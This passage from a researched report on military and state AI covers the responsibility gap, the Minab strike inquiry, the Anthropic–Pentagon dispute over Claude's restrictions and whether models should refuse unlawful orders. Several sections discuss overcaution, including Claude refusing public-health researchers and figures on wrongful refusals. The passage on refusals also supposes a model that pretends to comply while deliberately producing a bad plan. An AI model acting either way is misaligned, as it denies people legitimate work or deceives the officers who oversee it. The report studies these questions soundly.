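It also helps to reduce how much a state loses if it holds back while its rival delegates. If the value of being the slower side rises from 1 to 1.8, *p* only has to be more than about 29%. Fibre-optic drones reduce this loss in a small way, because they let an army keep its pilots despite jamming. Submarines do the same for nuclear weapons, because a country whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait to find out whether a warning is real.

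An agreement could also reduce the gain from cheating. With the original numbers, a state would have no reason to cheat if it expected to lose more than one point by doing so, for instance if it had a 50% chance of being caught and losing three points. But cheating is hard to detect, because a drone that chooses its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that only follows an operator's choice. The proof may come only from wreckage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement exists for software, which is one of the problems facing the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

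Until there is one, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes confidence-building measures, which rely on openness instead of limits, as more promising. For example, two rivals could notify each other before testing autonomous weapons near a border, or agree on how to report accidents. Both could still delegate, but these measures could raise *p* and would give their leaders some chance of recognising an accident before responding to it.

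## Who answers when an AI-supported decision harms someone?

If a soldier shoots a prisoner, a court can ask whether he knew the man had surrendered and whether he could have held his fire. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody who had that kind of knowledge and control. He called this the responsibility gap.

### How blame runs out

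Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. If a factory press crushes a worker's hand, perhaps the manufacturer built it badly or the operator ignored the manual.
3. A learning machine works out its own rules from data and may keep changing them after it leaves the factory. Neither its makers nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
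4. When such a machine does harm, all of these people may therefore fall short of the conditions for blame.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or live with the gap.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose badly. The commander sent it out but did not pick the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed an army may kill in war only if someone can fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths, so he concluded using such a weapon is unethical.

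In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) write that the parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody programmed, for instance by corrupting the goals of battle-management software so that it aims weapons inaccurately.

The argument is much weaker for the systems described so far. The Israeli officers who used Lavender reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so they could foresee thousands of errors even though they could not tell which names would be wrong. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible for hitting someone even though he could not foresee whom he would hit.

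### Who could answer instead

A common reply to Sparrow is that the commander answers for choosing to use the weapon. This works if she knew roughly how often the weapon fails. If it was wrong 1% of the time in tests but 10% of the time in battle, she may not be to blame for failing to foresee the harm. But whoever approved the weapon based on those tests should have known whether the tests resembled battle.

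A state can also answer for a harm when no individual is guilty. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which a UN body of lawyers completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs, including its army, counts as the state's own. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, apply this to cyber weapons. If a military command fields the system, the attack counts as the state's conduct whether a person or a program carried it out. They point out that lawyers more often cite a different rule, for groups outside the state, which is much harder to satisfy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even financing rebels in Nicaragua, equipping them and selecting their targets did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A state cannot use that defence for its own army's drones, because the army is part of the state.

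The state must still have broken a rule, so it may owe the victims nothing if its forces took every feasible precaution. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has therefore proposed "war torts", which would make states liable for serious harm by their autonomous weapons without proof of anyone's guilt. Compensation would help a bereaved family, but taxpayers would fund it, so it might do little to change how the officers who took the risk behave. Zampaglione and colleagues note that personal accountability has long deterred harmful acts.

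Armed forces can also close much of the gap beforehand, by giving particular people duties that they are able to carry out:

| Person | Duty | Evidence of whether they did it |
|---|---|---|
| Manager of the intelligence database | Recheck old entries | Date and result of the last check |
| Software supplier | Test the system and disclose known faults | Test reports and warnings to the customer |
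| Official who approves the system | Limit its use to conditions like those in the tests | The approval and its conditions |
| Commander | Give reviewers enough time and separate evidence | Staffing, workload and orders |
| Reviewer | Look for reasons not to strike | Evidence opened and reasons given |

If all five did their duty and civilians still died, the deaths were an error, and nobody deserves blame, much as nobody does when a car's brakes fail the day after a careful inspection. A small gap in responsibility remains, but it is mainly a problem of compensation. If nobody had these duties, some senior official is usually to blame for not assigning them.

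### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest operator, who had little power to prevent the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been streaming a television show on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment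 in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Decades earlier, Bainbridge had described the same attention problem in factories. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would be as easy to prosecute as Vasquez, although more senior officers had decided how many names to approve.

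### What a commander has to know

Under international criminal law, a commander can be guilty in two main ways. She can order an unlawful attack, or she can fail to prevent or punish crimes by her subordinates. The second is called command responsibility.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to AI because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a program cannot commit one. If software made the fatal mistake and no soldier acted criminally, prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander's own order was criminal. The doctrine still applies when human subordinates use software criminally, for example by approving strikes they know to be unlawful.

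Courts differ on how much a commander must have known about her subordinates' crimes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers military commanders who knew or "should have known". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required more. In the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, it held that he must have had information that actually put him on notice, and that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Malik and colleagues infer that knowing what an autonomous system might do could fall short of this standard, and that a very fast system may give no warning before the harm occurs.

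A commander's liability for the attack itself depends partly on whether she disregarded a known risk that the target was civilian (recklessness) or failed to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed (negligence). In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians but negligence was not. Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) have generally read their statute as requiring more than recklessness, so a reckless commander could be convicted under the tribunal's standard but acquitted at the ICC.

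Armies may also require intent when they judge their own soldiers. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

### One family, two commanders

Suppose software labels buildings as weapons stores or homes. Later checks have found that each label is right 95% of the time, while officers working alone are right 85% of the time.

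The software labels a house a weapons store, the commander acts on the label, and a family dies. If he had no other information and could not feasibly have got any, and if the software's 95% record came from similar places, he acted reasonably and the deaths were an error.

But suppose a drone was filming the yard, and the film, which the software did not use, showed children's bicycles. If bicycles are ten times as likely outside a home as outside a weapons store, the odds of a weapons store fall from 19:1 to 19:10, leaving about a 34% chance that the house was a home. If he watched the film, understood this and attacked anyway, he was reckless. If he could have watched it but didn't bother, he was negligent and broke the duty to take precautions, but he probably did not commit a war crime.

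Now suppose the software labels the house a home, but a different commander overrules it because an informant says there are rockets inside. She attacks, and the family dies. The informant is nine times as likely to report rockets when they are there as when they are not. The odds of a weapons store were 1 to 19 before the report and 9 to 19 after it, so the house was still about 68% likely to be a home. If she knew both track records, she was reckless. Suppose the informant had instead sent a recent photograph of the rockets, which was 200 times as likely if they were there as if they were not. The chance of a weapons store would then have been about 91%, and overruling the software might have been reasonable, even if the photograph later turned out to be fake.

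Although the software had a better record than either commander, their guilt depends on what evidence they had that the software lacked, and on how strong it was. A court must also judge them by what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly, though wrongly, believed that Soviet troops were about to attack.

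For the first commander, investigators would most need a record of whether the drone film was on his screen. For the second, they would most need a record of what the informant sent her and why she believed it. They would also need the software's version, since an update may have made it less accurate. Even a complete log could show that the film was open for four minutes, but not that the first commander noticed the bicycles.

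A commander can also overrule software by declining to attack a target it recommends. If the target really is a weapons store and rockets from it kill civilians the next day, she is unlikely to be prosecuted, because the law of war rarely requires anyone to attack. Her superiors may still blame her for ignoring a system with a better record than her own. An officer who worries about this may follow the software even when the law gives her good reason not to.

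### What the UN mission found at Minab

On 17 September 2026, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings on the Minab school strike in a report that also covers Iran's killing of protesters. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission based the whole report on interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video and 75 documents from Iran's government. It could not enter the country.

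KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* explains how the mission identified the attacker and the target. Only the United States, among the parties to the war, has Tomahawk missiles, and news reports said that a preliminary American inquiry had found US forces responsible. The school was clearly identifiable, and the mission found no sign of military use. Because survivors said the school had been hit twice, the mission concluded that it was the "intended point of impact" and had not been hit by a stray missile. That conclusion means the attackers aimed at the building, but not that they knew it was a school.

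The mission found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the target was military, and that this "went beyond negligence" (Los Angeles Times). It concluded that US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (The Daily Beast, *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*). It also found that the US "acted wilfully", with recklessness as the mental element (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission therefore found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

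"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction. ICC judges use the same phrase when they decide whether to issue an arrest warrant. The mission noted that the US had not answered its requests for information or fully published its own investigation. The mission therefore had to infer what American planners knew.

The finding on verification seems well supported, given the school's website and the satellite images. The finding on awareness is weaker, because an outdated database by itself suggests only negligence. The case for recklessness depends largely on whether CNN's sources are right that warnings were ignored. "Indiscriminate" may also be the wrong word, since it usually describes an attack not aimed at a specific military objective, and these missiles were aimed at a particular building that the planners apparently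 believed was military.

Legal specialists have also criticised the mission's analysis. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects its reasoning, although the author has no doubt that the US committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

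The mission's finding is about a state, but a criminal court would have to find a particular person guilty. An analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019 but presumably did not know of any plan to bomb it. The officers who approved the strike may never have seen that note. Together, American personnel knew enough to spare the school, but perhaps no individual knew enough to be guilty of recklessness.

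The report is not binding, though Hindustan Times notes that it adds to evidence international courts could eventually use. The ICC is an unlikely venue because neither the US nor Iran has joined it. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the White House accused the UN human-rights body of "spouting unserious nonsense" (The Indian Express, *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*). The closest thing to an official admission came in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). In July, President Trump told Fox News he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

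### When no official can explain the score

A similar problem arises within a country when an agency detains someone or cuts her benefits because of a computer-generated score. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process generally entitles her to know the reasons and contest them. She can do neither if the official knows only the score.

Idaho used a formula to set how much help disabled adults could receive, and some of them suddenly lost a large part of their help. When they asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. A court made the state disclose it, and the plaintiffs found that it relied on badly flawed data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the system violated due process.

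That same year, Wisconsin's highest court was more accepting of secrecy. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The program's maker would not disclose how it weighted his answers. The court upheld the sentence but said that a score must not determine a sentence and must come with written warnings about its limits. Those warnings do not identify which answers raised a defendant's score, so he still cannot show that the program weighted them badly.

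Officials can also use a score to hide a deliberate policy. ICE used software that recommended whether to detain or release immigrants while their cases were pending. In 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. The share of low-risk detainees it released in New York fell from about 47% to 3%, according to civil-liberties lawyers who sued. Officers could still say they had consulted a risk assessment. If the lawyers were right about the purpose of the change, it was an abuse. In 2020, a federal judge ordered ICE to assess each person individually.

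Disclosure is enough when a company is hiding a simple formula, but it helps less with a large learned model, which even its developers may be unable to explain. For detention and essential benefits, a better rule would require the agency to justify its decision with facts the person can dispute. "You missed two court dates" would meet this standard, because a defendant who was in the hospital on one of those dates could produce the record. If the agency has only a model's score, it should not be able to detain her.

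### What stands in the way of redress

The families at Minab cannot see the target file, which is secret. They also have little prospect of suing in American courts, because the law that lets people sue the US government for negligence excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime.

Suing the supplier is hard too. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over faulty designs if the government approved the design and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of. At Minab, the government can blame the software for not catching stale data, while Palantir can blame the government for supplying it. The supplier may also have no records to produce if its contract forbids keeping them.

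Sometimes the evidence may not exist. When Centcom could not tell Airwars whether AI had played a part in a strike that killed a man, his relatives could not establish whether software had misidentified him.

### Logs and reports to legislatures

Requiring agencies to keep logs would cost little, because the logs would take up little storage. If the record of each target took up one megabyte, a day with 1,000 targets would produce one gigabyte, which is smaller than many film files. Protecting the logs is harder, because the unit under investigation has a reason to destroy them. An inspector outside the chain of command should hold a copy, and a missing log should count against the agency when someone claims compensation.

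A badly designed log could make the moral crumple zone worse. Software easily records what the reviewer clicked and how long she took, but it doesn't automatically record that a general demanded 1,000 targets by morning or that a minister cut the staff who checked targets for schools. Unless the log includes those decisions, investigators will have more detailed evidence about the reviewer than about the senior people who shaped her work.

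Malik and colleagues propose reports to legislatures as well, for autonomous cyber weapons that could affect civilian infrastructure. Within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon, the government would tell a committee with access to secrets what the weapon may attack and what side effects it might have. The government would also confirm that it had assessed proportionality and recorded who was responsible. The committee could privately question the staff who did the review, because writing a false summary is easier than keeping a false story consistent under questioning. Malik and colleagues acknowledge they know of no direct test of this idea.

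A comparison of oversight committees in the UK, the US, India, Germany, France and Australia found that at most one could lawfully receive such a report today. The same law that gives a committee access to secrets often denies it information about current operations. Most of these countries would therefore need to change their laws before their committees could receive one.

A cyberattack can be over well before the 72 hours are up, so the report may come too late to stop it. But it would give the committee a date and the names of people to question. A report on every air strike target would overwhelm any committee. It would make more sense to require one after every strike that may have killed civilians, and whenever the armed forces adopt a targeting system, lower the score at which someone becomes a target, or cut the time for review.

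A committee controlled by the government's allies might ignore all of these reports, and a committee that does ask questions still needs a way to get answers. In May 2026, Cooper told members of Congress that he was committed to transparency about Minab, but in September officials said the unreleased investigation had been nearly complete for several months. A legal deadline would at least have forced the Pentagon to either publish a version of the report or openly break the law.

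## Can the companies that build the models limit what governments do with them?

A company that builds an AI system can set conditions on its use before handing it to an army, while legislatures usually learn what the army did with it afterwards. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) could use Claude. In 2026, two American courts had to decide what action the government may take against a company that sets such conditions.

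### From a contract to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

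In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written with AI surveillance in mind, since an agency can lawfully buy enough data to follow a whole population. He also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

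Around this time, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's records do not show whether the executive doubted that the operation was legal or that Claude could do the job. Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection, but officials had begun to doubt they could depend on Claude.

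On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second implies that they cannot do without it.

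Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later took a narrower view in court, where they said, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, that defence contractors could still use Claude for their other work.

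Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, because the newer law sends such cases straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September,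 it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws:

| | Section 3252 (California) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
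| Does motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

Lin held that a company openly insisting on its contract terms did not fit the first definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, held that Anthropic fit the second because it "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought they were legally irrelevant.

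The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the wording does not explain. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of what it said. The courts were partly judging different actions, since Lin's case also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. A dispute over military contract terms does not seem to justify making the Treasury stop using Claude. Hegseth's announcement, which accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", also supports Lin's reading. The D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower exclusion, for which the contract dispute is a more believable reason.

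The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented from Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that was open about its product's limits. "I cannot agree that this is the scenario the Congress had in mind," she wrote, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reproduces a passage that wrongly names her as the majority's author, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the 2018 law's definition.

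On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach "every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's order still blocks the broader measures.

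### When is a refusal a security risk?

The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", based on the dispute over the overseas operation and on requests that Claude had refused. In 2025, Claude declined some questions from researchers at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to PJ Media, the record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

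Lin was less impressed by the public-health case. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. A model that sensibly refuses to discuss a dangerous virus with a stranger is making a mistake if it also refuses the scientists whose job is to contain the virus. An unintended refusal like this could be serious in a war.

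The courts also had to decide how much influence Anthropic has over a model the military already uses. Michael's memo to Hegseth had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, a claim the government later dropped. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot see the requests, alter the model or switch it off. But the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the models and could supply new versions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

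Companies can influence how governments use their models by releasing new versions, which could refuse more than the ones they replace. But the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it and could reject one that refused too much. These tests can miss rare refusals, just as they can miss a targeting system's rare mistakes. A model that accepted all of 1,000 test requests could still plausibly refuse 30 of an army's next 10,000 requests.

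The same is true of any company's model. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The risk specific to Anthropic is that it might deliberately add restrictions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The Pentagon's evidence for this is weaker because Anthropic had been giving up most of its restrictions rather than adding more.

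### Contract, access and training

A company can limit a government's use of its model by writing restrictions into the contract, controlling access to the model, or training the model to refuse.

Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon were contract terms, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. A contract can describe a whole programme, such as an operation to watch millions of Americans, but if the customer breaks the terms in secret, the company may never find out.

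A company has more power when it controls access to its model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can block certain requests or close an account. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored requests for risk, and Anthropic could not see the scores. An army has good reasons to insist on such limits, because a supplier that can read its requests may learn its plans, and one that can cut off access may do so during a battle.

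A model trained to refuse certain requests can do so even when the company can't see how it is being used, but the model often has information about only a small part of what the customer is doing. A request to summarise one woman's public posts looks harmless, but it could be one of a million that together amount to mass surveillance. A request to check a photograph for a tank doesn't show whether an officer will review the answer or a drone will fire immediately. Training is therefore poorly suited to enforcing the two restrictions Anthropic cared about most. An inspector with a security clearance could see both the requests and what the military did with the answers, which neither the company nor the model can do.

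### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. By its own account, it accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept limits of all three kinds. Under the contract, its AI would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and some of its security-cleared staff would stay involved. A few days later, after criticism, it said the contract would also rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought data.

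OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends on the Pentagon's own policy. If the Pentagon stops requiring human control of some weapon, OpenAI's clause stops requiring it too, unless a law still does. But OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a message to his staff, but he was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, and outsiders cannot test the safety layer.

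The other two companies' terms are known mainly from news reports. xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February 2026. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Reportedly, the agreement states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations. If so, Google may have little power to act if it thinks the Pentagon has ignored that statement.

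### Should a model refuse an unlawful order?

The Pentagon's formula covers only lawful uses, so in principle a model could operate under it and still refuse unlawful orders. But someone has to decide which orders are unlawful. If the company decides, its lawyers gain influence over military operations. If the Pentagon decides, the model may follow any order the Pentagon's lawyers have approved, including one that a court would later rule unlawful.

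Soldiers face a similar problem, and armies usually require them to presume that an order is lawful but refuse one that is obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A model could follow the same rule, refusing to draft a plan for killing prisoners but deferring to a commander who thought that destroying a bridge justified the risk to a nearby house. It would still follow many unlawful orders, because whether a strike is lawful often depends on facts that the model cannot check.

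Even a narrow rule would cause some wrongful refusals. Suppose a model refuses 95% of unlawful orders but also 1% of lawful ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 orders in a mostly law-abiding army and in an abusive one.

| Unlawful orders among the 10,000 | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Share of refusals that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | about 1% |
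| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | about 91% |

Almost every refusal in a law-abiding army is a nuisance, so officers will soon want to switch the feature off. But if the government turns abusive, most refusals will be justified, and the feature will be hard to add because the people in charge won't want it. Tolerating the nuisance in good times keeps the feature in place in case that happens. The model's makers can make it easier to tolerate by reducing wrongful refusals.

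The harm a refusal does also depends on when it comes. If a model declines to help plan an operation for next month, the staff can ask a lawyer, use another model or do the work themselves. If it declines while a missile is approaching a ship, the crew may die. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement would not have worked for missile defence.

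A warship crew's defence against missiles should not depend on whether a general-purpose chatbot agrees to help. It would be safer to use a specialised system whose limits the navy has tested and agreed beforehand, and to allow refusals in planning, where there is time to resolve them. A model that refuses should also say so. If it pretended to comply but deliberately produced a bad plan, officers could not tell its objections from its mistakes, and soldiers might die carrying out the plan.

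Refusals by AI could partly make up for the loss of refusals by people, which have sometimes stopped coups. They might even work better in offices, where a clerk handling one file may not notice that all the files belong to members of the same opposition party. But they are a poor substitute for a soldier's refusal. A government that dislikes one model's refusals can buy another model, or download one and train the refusals away, while it cannot so easily replace thousands of soldiers. A soldier can also testify afterwards about what he was told to do. And if a model doesn't refuse an order, officers may come to treat that as legal approval and carry out orders they would otherwise have hesitated to follow.

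### An elected government or a private company?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position say that decisions about war belong to people voters can remove. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but neither can dismiss Amodei. People who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object if another company's owner opposed an alliance and forbade the use of his model to defend an ally under attack. Katsas wrote that both fears in the case were serious, that an AI would shut down in battle and that an unconstrained AI would invent targets. But in his view, "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must weigh them.

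The government also has practical reasons to worry about depending on a supplier. Anthropic was the first company to deploy a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Even after declaring the company a risk, Hegseth required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Buying a model does not necessarily give the Pentagon the right to change it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual-property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade their AI systems. Those rights would make the Pentagon less dependent on a supplier's goodwill, but would also let it remove refusals the supplier had trained into the model.

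Supporters of Anthropic's position say that refusing to sell a product doesn't give a company command of the military. They argue that a company should be able to refuse to supply its product for a use in which it believes the product will fail, and that it may know more than the buyer about how the model fails. Requiring that uses be lawful also provides less protection, they argue, when the executive writes some of the rules, interprets others in secret and classifies the results. The people who would be watched or killed have no part in the negotiation, so the supplier may be the only party to it with a reason to object on their behalf.

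Both arguments can be partly right. The Pentagon does not have to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its suppliers. It could have ended the contract, which Amodei had offered to help it do, and that would have removed any veto Anthropic supposedly had over the Pentagon's own use of AI. The Pentagon also had a legitimate interest in what its contractors built for it, but it could probably have protected that interest by specifying which models they could use. Declaring Anthropic a national-security risk went further and threatened the company's business with others. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

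The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may also apply well beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the example of a logistics company that will not send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. If its refusal could disrupt the military's work, it is not obvious why that refusal would be treated differently from Anthropic's. The law covers information technology, which should exclude most such companies, but it might apply to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Henderson warned that a contractor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

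### If a rival supplies the same model

The effect of a company's refusal depends on whether the government can buy a comparable model elsewhere. If it can't, the refusal may stop the project, and the complaint about a private veto is strong. If a rival can supply one the next day, the refusal has little effect. It is inconsistent to call the same restriction both a dangerous veto and an empty gesture, although it may be partly each while rivals catch up. If the next-best company is four months behind, for instance, a refusal may delay the use of a new capability by about four months.

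The government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose five companies could do the work, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In reality, the companies influence each other. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after the public argument began. But the companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, which gives them a reason to accept the next demand quietly. If they agreed to refuse together, they might face questions under competition law.

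A company's refusal can be useful even if a rival accepts the government's terms. Switching suppliers takes time and money, and the replacement may do the job less well. The dispute also made public what the Pentagon had asked for and what Anthropic would not allow, which members of Congress and the press might not otherwise have known. Legislators can now consider whether to permit or forbid those specific uses. Unlike a company's restriction, a law against mass domestic surveillance would apply whichever model the government bought.

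## What do laws and institutions forbid, and do they bind?

A law can bind every AI supplier, which no company's contract can do. But it restrains a government only if it covers the agency concerned and someone outside that agency can enforce it. Most rules on military and police AI fail at least one of these tests.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The parties include Russia and China but not the United States, Israel or India, although the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews of new weapons since the 1970s. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks that they carry them out.

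Software is harder to review than an artillery shell, because an update can change what a drone attacks. If a manufacturer releases an update every two weeks and a legal review takes three months, the lawyers will approve a version that is six or seven updates old. Targeting software such as Maven may escape review, since lawyers disagree about whether a program that only makes recommendations counts as either a weapon or a "means or method of warfare".

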